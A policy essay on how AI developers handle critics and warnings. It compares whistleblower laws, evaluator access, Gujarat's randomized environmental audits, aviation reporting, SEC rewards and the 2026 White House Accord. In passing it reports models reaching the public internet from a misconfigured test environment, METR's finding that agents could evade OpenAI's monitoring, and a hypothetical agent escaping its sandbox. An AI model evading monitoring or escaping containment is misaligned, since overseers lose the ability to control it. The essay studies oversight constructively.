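When only a few people can see a flaw, each person's decision to report it matters more. Suppose everyone who notices it has an independent 10% chance of reporting it to the authorities. If 100 people notice it, somebody will almost certainly report it. If only five do, the chance that anyone reports it is 41%. If two of those five are contractors who keep quiet because no law protects them, the chance falls to 27%.

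California's legislators created a similar problem when they dropped contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) acknowledged that this left red-teamers and auditors unprotected. According to LawAI, developers often use contractors for that work. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the federal bill of that name might also leave out contracted evaluators. A version that Senators Grassley and Coons proposed in June 2026, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, would cover contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) object in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the bills still cover only people whom a company pays, which excludes unpaid academics.

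California requires large developers to send a state agency a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the developer writes the summary and the public can't read it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The public therefore has no equivalent of Pinnacle's odds for unreleased models.

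### Learning who was right

Some disputes about AI can be settled as quickly as a bet on a football match. If a researcher says that a certain prompt defeats a safeguard, the developer can try it the same afternoon. The comparison with betting holds well in these cases, and a developer that keeps dismissing such a critic has little excuse.

Warnings about rare disasters, though, are hard to test. As the earlier calculation showed, ten years without an accident are only weak evidence against a critic who expected one, and few AI models stay in use nearly that long. A developer can retire a model before anyone learns whether a warning about it was right, then say that the warning doesn't apply to the next one. Critics can likewise avoid being proved wrong by moving their prediction to the next model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted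 researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it will make it harder to settle what else the prototype might have done.

This uncertainty also makes it hard to write a law about warnings. LawAI objects that AI risks are so new and uncertain that an employee can seldom tell whether a danger would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A flaw certain to kill 49 people would fall below the threshold, while one with a 2% chance of killing 1,000 might exceed it if a court thought 2% was enough. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball".

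The Public Press goes further and concludes that the law protects almost nobody until harm has occurred, which seems too pessimistic. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and LawAI reads it as covering concerns that have not yet led to harm.

Industry groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In a joint letter quoted by the California Legislature (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations say that in research "there may be significant disagreement on what actions constitute risk". They wanted a clear line between protected and unprotected reports, and praised existing laws for protecting reports of illegal acts. Managers do need to know which disagreements the law protects. But protecting only reports of illegal acts leaves out dangers that no law covers yet, and for rare disasters, proof of the danger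 may come too late to help. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident and told the government.

### When the finding itself is dangerous

A bookmaker that hears about a mistaken price can change it in seconds, which makes the information useless. A prompt that extracts instructions for a weapon may stay dangerous for months, because the developer may not know how to stop it from working. Software has a similar problem, though betting does not, and AI developers can fairly claim the same right as the PHP team to some time before a flaw is published.

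The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have argued against laws with whistleblower protections on the ground that these could expose trade secrets. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic said that SB 1047's wording could encourage spurious reports that leaked intellectual property or disrupted companies over matters barely related to catastrophe. It also wanted the bill to exclude contractors from the protections, because the wording seemed to cover "anything from data labelers to food vendors". In August it still called the protections "overly expansive", though it thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

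Anthropic supported SB 53 a year later, and its letter of support listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the things the bill would provide. By then the bill no longer covered contractors. It isn't clear who asked for that change, because the office of Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, would not tell the Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and the exposure of proprietary information. Gandhi partly agreed with them, arguing that the more people a law protects, the more of them may use it unfairly. His view carries some weight because Encode, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed, has little reason to favour developers.

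OpenAI's position on SB 53 is disputed. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents and says the company preferred a national policy. Jason Kwon has denied that the company opposed the bill, and the Assembly committee's list of opponents does not include OpenAI.

Bullock and Arnold accept that a very broad whistleblower law might let a disgruntled employee steal technical secrets and hand them to a competitor. But they point out that the federal bill protects only reports made to government officials or inside the company. California's law also has limits: it exempts whistleblower reports from public records requests and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

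The industry groups also objected that criminals or foreign governments might get hold of the risk summaries that developers send to the state. That is a fair concern about any government database, but a useful warning can contain very little worth stealing. For example, an investigator could start from the statement "The model helped plan an attack in 30 of 100 tests, and managers released it anyway," while a rival would learn almost nothing from it about how to build the model.

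Secrecy can even strengthen the case for whistleblowers. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that whistleblowing may suit AI because trade secrecy and copyright can block other kinds of disclosure. It adds that more than fifty federal statutes now contain whistleblower protections. The Public Press points out that the protections in aviation, car making and rail, which also have trade secrets, cover contractors as well as employees. Legislators could have excluded the food vendors and still protected the people who test models.

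A developer that alone decides which findings are too dangerous to publish can withhold an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of sharing evidence of serious risk with governments "where appropriate", subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". That wording lets the company decide each time how much to tell them.

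*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee including an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert decide whether to withhold material. The committee would have to state who could misuse the material and how, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. A public log would record what kind of material the committee had withheld and which members had signed the decision. Anyone who thought the restriction too broad could appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the first decision. These rules would make it harder to use danger as a pretext for withholding material, but even a log entry could help an attacker. Chainguard found the PHP flaw within a day of hearing only that something was coming.

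Some risks come from the testing itself. OpenAI reports that Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models' hacking skills, misconfigured a test environment and gave the models access to the public internet. The incident is a good reason to check a tester's security before handing over a capable model, but a weaker reason to prefer testing by the developer, because OpenAI's own environment also failed to contain its models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests letting evaluators examine sensitive details, such as the settings of a safety filter, for a limited time under monitored conditions.

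The danger of some findings justifies delaying publication, leaving out technical details and screening testers, but not keeping the conclusion from the authorities or leaving testers open to retaliation. An evaluator can often publish the result and withhold the method. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a summary that covers the findings, the reviewers' access and the main uncertainties but leaves out detailed evidence. It also considers announcing only that a review took place, but notes that outsiders would then learn nothing about what the reviewers found.

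### Critics whom developers invite in

The strongest evidence in the developers' favour is that some of them ask for criticism and let others read it. OpenAI allowed METR to publish the conclusion that AI agents could have evaded OpenAI's monitoring. Anthropic let METR use the company's private estimates to disagree with it in public. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, which must have been expensive. Bookmakers that restrict winning customers do nothing comparable for them.

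In this respect, developers may be more like Pinnacle, which accepts skilled customers because they improve its odds. A developer that invites METR in can learn about flaws before they cause trouble. But Pinnacle has to pay every winning bet, whereas a developer can choose which findings to act on. The developer can also choose its critics, as managers do on conference calls. Sayidali and colleagues worry that rules allowing a company to grant a researcher access also allow it to withdraw that access when the researcher finds something inconvenient.

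A fair test would compare how often developers publish and act on findings that are easy to fix with how often they do so for findings that would delay or stop a model. Similar rates would be good evidence that developers want to hear criticism. One delayed model is encouraging but not nearly enough to establish a rate.

Developers also differ from one another, as bookmakers do. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Most of the openness described here comes from two companies, so it should not be credited to the whole industry.

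### What the known cases leave out

Nearly every AI case in this account is one that somebody made public. Ten publicly known cases of developers silencing a critic would imply about 20 cases in total if half of all silenced critics eventually go public, but about 1,000 if only 1% do. Even someone who knew the total couldn't calculate a rate of suppression without also knowing how many people had raised concerns.

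Many cases probably stay hidden. Sayidali and colleagues cite a US Government Accountability Office report that found sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage employees from reporting even when courts would not enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. The company that sent the AI Whistleblower Initiative a cease-and-desist letter is still unnamed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that letting developers leave a review partway through could persuade more of them to join, but secret exits like those METR allowed would hide which developers left.

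Successes also stay hidden. If an engineer points out a flaw and the team fixes it within days, no newspaper will write about it. The known cases could therefore make developers look better or worse than they are.

Comparisons between companies are especially unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in this evidence far more often than Meta or xAI, partly because they let in more testers and have made it easier for former staff to speak. A company that let in no testers and stopped everyone from speaking would produce hardly any cases. Stubben and Welch found a similar pattern in internal reports, where the companies with the fewest complaints were not the healthiest.

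Studies of whistleblowers in other industries can't supply the missing rate. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. These cases can show what motivates whistleblowers and how reporting unfolds, but they necessarily omit people who never spoke up.

Betting regulators solved this problem by asking bookmakers about every account. California will soon have a much more limited count. From 1 January 2027, its attorney general must report each year, in anonymous and combined form, on the whistleblower reports received under SB 53. The figures will leave out concerns that employees raised only with their managers, and will not identify the developers. A very low number could mean safety staff had little to report or were afraid to come forward.

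The table rates the comparison on each point, first with bookmakers and then with the closest of the other institutions.

| Point | Comparison with bookmakers | Closest other comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Weak | Strong with Boeing |
| Other ways to find the error | Strong for released models, weak for unreleased ones | Strong with Boeing, where only insiders knew the test results |
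| Learning who was right | Strong for flaws that testers can reproduce, weak for rare disasters | Strong with Boeing, where six years separated a simulator warning from the first crash |
| Danger in the finding | Weak | Strong with software makers |
| Inviting critics | Weak with those that restrict winners, stronger with Pinnacle | Strong with software bounties for cheap repairs, untested for very costly findings |
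| How often critics are silenced | Untested, because no regulator has counted AI cases | Untested |

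## Which arrangements get costly findings heard?

An institution can keep a costly finding quiet by silencing the person who made it, or by paying people in a way that gives them no reason to look. We can therefore compare arrangements for hearing critics by who can suppress a finding and who pays the person who makes it. The best evidence that these two things matter comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed both for about half of the factories, chosen at random.

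### Auditors whom the factory cannot choose

Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of the factories with the greatest potential to pollute. For most plants of the kind in the trial, a private auditor visits three times, measures what the plant releases into the air and water, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for an inaccurate report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

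But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system at 473 plants in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010 they put about half of the plants under new rules:

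1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

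The other plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with the colleges' own under each system.

| | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
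| Airborne particle readings that the colleges found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, presumably because a plant that passes narrowly attracts less attention than one that looks unusually clean.

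The reform changed how audit firms reported rather than finding more honest ones. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant that had not chosen its auditor than at one that had.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of water pollution, at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, a fall of that size would equal about 1.4 times the legal limit. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. It drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

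Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

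Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. They also can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them as a package. Auditors reported more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the reformed system got it at the same time. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking.

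The reform stopped plants from dismissing an auditor over an unwelcome report or shopping around for a lenient auditor. Plants could still avoid the audit, and roughly three in ten under each system filed no report in a given year. The regulator could also still choose which findings to act on, because the reform didn't make it respond to small violations.

### Confidential reports from pilots

A pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude already knows about a problem that an auditor would have to look for. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's crew.

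The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports through what is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic can send NASA a report with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then remove anything that identifies the sender and return the strip, which serves as dated proof of filing. The FAA may not use the report to punish the sender unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

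If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, the strip still gives the pilot limited immunity. The FAA can record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or a pilot who was unfit to fly.

NASA has received about two million safety reports since 1976, and recently about 100,000 a year. Reports don't go through the employer first, so the employer can't stop them. Pilots who report get protection instead of money. The public pays for NASA's analysts and the FAA gives up some penalties, which is fairly little to give up for hearing about near misses before similar incidents cause crashes.

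The number of reports is a poor guide to how often something goes wrong, though. Pilots have the most reason to report mistakes the FAA might punish, so a rise in reports of altitude errors could mean more errors or only stricter enforcement. NASA doesn't verify most reports, and once it has returned the strip identifying the pilot, nobody can ask the pilot further questions.

NASA also can't make anyone act on a report. In November 2018, between the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a captain used the system to call the aircraft's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The FAA had already ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with false sensor readings, and it let the aircraft keep flying. One angry report isn't enough to ground a fleet, but even though the captain had got past every obstacle an employer could create, the warning still depended on the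 regulator's response.

A similar system could help AI developers learn from one another's near misses, such as an agent that briefly escaped its test environment because an engineer had misconfigured it. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft. If only five people knew about a failure in an unreleased model, their employer could narrow the source of an unnamed report to those five. The limited immunity would also protect AI engineers less, because they have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, and a regulator can't waive the employer's punishment.

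### Rewards from the securities regulator

Money can compensate critics for risks that confidentiality doesn't remove. Under a 2010 law, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties over $1 million. The payments come from a fund of penalties paid by companies that broke the law. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they have a lawyer, and an SEC rule bars companies from using contracts to stop people reporting possible violations.

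The average award of about $5 million makes reporting sound more profitable than it is. By September 2024 the SEC had received more than 100,000 tips, and fewer than one in 200 had led to an award. The $2.2 billion it has paid averages about $20,000 per tip, though an employee with documents proving a large fraud can expect far more.

In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies that the law newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies that similar state laws already covered, and found that fraud became less likely at the newly exposed companies. Researchers can count only detected frauds, but rewards ought to bring more of them to light, which would raise the count rather than lower it. The comparison relies on the two groups being alike in other respects, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

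Critics of the programme worried that rewards would attract worthless complaints. In the year to September 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and it has to sort through them all. But Heese and colleagues studied whistleblower lawsuits over fraud against the government and found that stronger financial incentives increased both the number of cases and the proportion that settled. If the money had mainly attracted nonsense, that proportion would probably have fallen.

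Companies worried instead that staff would bypass their internal reporting systems and go straight to the SEC. The SEC doesn't require employees to report internally first, but doing so can increase their award. If they then go to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats their tip as if it had arrived on the day they told the company. According to the SEC's annual reports, about four in five of the insiders who received awards had raised the problem internally first. That figure leaves out everyone whose tip didn't lead to an award, so it doesn't measure how often employees in general report internally first.

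Since 2018, employees have also had a legal reason to skip the internal system. The Supreme Court ruled that year that the 2010 law protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager may have to rely on older, weaker protections.

Rewards of this kind make contracts of silence less effective and dismissal easier to bear, but they are paid only when there is a penalty. An engineer whose warning leads a company to repair a product before anyone breaks the law earns no award. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor earned the accuracy bonus whether the plant was clean or dirty. A share of penalties would not help AI staff who warn of dangers that break no law.

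### A proposal for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes regular audits of the leading AI developers. Auditors would use a company's confidential information to check its claims about safety and security, and would judge its practices against relevant standards. Miles Brundage of AVERI, a research institute that promotes such audits, led the project. Some of the other contributors are at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if audits became normal.

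The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first level matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for all leading developers. The second is a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole company as well as particular models. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

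Auditors would get more access at higher levels. They might examine a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power, and records of how managers reached decisions. They would also interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version.

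An audit would also expire when the facts behind it changed. Companies update their models so often that its conclusions can become misleading within days. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko raises the related problem that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A new body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US board has overseen company accountants since the scandals of the early 2000s. Auditors and good-faith researchers would get safe harbors if they followed established practices.

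These rules would protect critics against legal threats and refusals of access, and make it harder for a company to limit what they see. They don't settle how auditors should be paid. The proposal's executive summary only calls for "urgently" exploring payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat's experience suggests that payment matters as much as the other protections. Its old rules for auditors were also strict on paper, but they failed while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

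The comparison with Gujarat is a little unfair to AI evaluators, many of whom work for non-profits and care a great deal about the result. But even an unpaid evaluator such as METR needs a developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

### The White House Accord's auditors

Six companies have now promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection in the two-page agreement. Each company is to control the risks from its models during training and use, and an internal team is to check that the controls work. An independent outside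 auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in early December, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. None of the dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish.

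A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will presumably check it against. If the auditor helps draft the standards, they may be better, but the auditor will then be judging its own work. If the company writes them alone, it can choose standards it already meets.

The companies choose the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like hers, but her description of the gap is accurate. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would protect careful auditors from being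 undercut by careless ones. Careless auditors seem to have undercut careful ones in Gujarat, where the going price was too low to pay for the measurements.

A company that chooses its own auditor has a large advantage even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's controls are borderline, and each of six qualified auditors has an independent 50% chance of finding them inadequate. If someone else picks the auditor, the developer has a 50% chance of approval. If the developer can talk to all six first and work out who would approve the controls, it has a 98% chance of finding at least one. The public would then read a qualified expert's sincere opinion without learning that the other five might have disagreed.

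The companies will presumably pay the auditors too, and nothing in the published commitments stops them from replacing an auditor whose conclusions they dislike. Only six companies are in the Accord, so an auditor dropped by one loses a sixth of this market, and the other five may learn why. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, but the commitments don't require the company to release them, so a company could keep a damning report private without breaking any commitment.

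The Accord may still achieve something. It commits Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to outside scrutiny, and SpaceX has so far made little such scrutiny public. A report to an independent board committee makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know, which was the chief engineer's defence at Boeing. A company might also choose a demanding auditor to convince sceptical customers. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that in markets with few auditors, a valuable reputation can encourage good work even when the client pays, but they add that this has not been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States.

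Auditors would not automatically be independent if the government chose or employed them. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US government's AI standards center, part of the Commerce Department, had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Evaluators also have political opponents, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. A government that picked auditors for their politics could exclude well-informed ones as effectively as a company could.

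The table compares the arrangements by who has power over a finding and who pays for it. It also includes two from earlier sections, bug bounties and AI whistleblower law.

| Arrangement | Who can stop or ignore the finding | Who pays the person who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audits | The plant, by hiring a more lenient auditor | The plant |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | The regulator, by not acting on it | A central fund |
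| Aviation reports | The FAA and airlines, by not acting on them | Nobody, but the reporter gets limited immunity |
| SEC rewards | The SEC, by not pursuing the case | A fund of penalties, and only after a successful case |
| Bug bounties | The company, if its terms forbid publication without consent | The company |
| California's AI whistleblower law | The company or authorities, by not acting on it | Nobody |
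| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, by not acting on it, though a regulator may see the full report | Not settled |
| White House Accord | The company, through its choice of auditor and control over publication | Presumably the company |

### Could AI developers have assigned auditors?

The Accord's companies could adopt much of the Gujarat reform without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, and a body that none of them controls could assign auditors at random from a list of qualified candidates. A second auditor could repeat a fifth of the first auditor's tests, without the first auditor or the company knowing in advance which ones.

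Repeating tests would work well for some findings. If an auditor reports that a safeguard blocked 99% of attempts to get instructions for a weapon, someone else can run the same attempts and compare the results. Repetition would work badly for a judgment about whether a future model might escape human control, because two careful experts could read the same evidence and disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator could then reward the auditor for guessing that person's opinion, as Prendergast's analyst was rewarded for guessing the manager's. The bonus should therefore apply only to tests with a clear answer.

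Random assignment also needs more auditors than AI has. More than 30 audit firms took part in the Gujarat trial each year, but only a handful of organisations have tested a leading developer's internal models. Learning how a developer works can take weeks, so replacing the auditor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated businesses. If an auditor were randomly assigned for, say, three years and the company could not dismiss them during that term, they would have time to learn, and the company still could not shop for a lenient auditor at the start.

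Developers would object that an outsider with deep access might leak their secrets, and that a second evaluator would double the number of outsiders. They could reasonably insist on security checks for each person. But a developer that could reject any auditor without giving a reason could keep rejecting them until it got the one it wanted, so somebody else would have to review its objections.

The audits would probably cost little compared with what the companies spend on training models. Acting on an unfavorable report could cost much more, because a company might have to delay a release while its rivals went ahead with theirs. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the plants with the most reason to fear that were the ones that reduced their pollution. The Accord gives nobody outside a company comparable power over a model that fails its audit.
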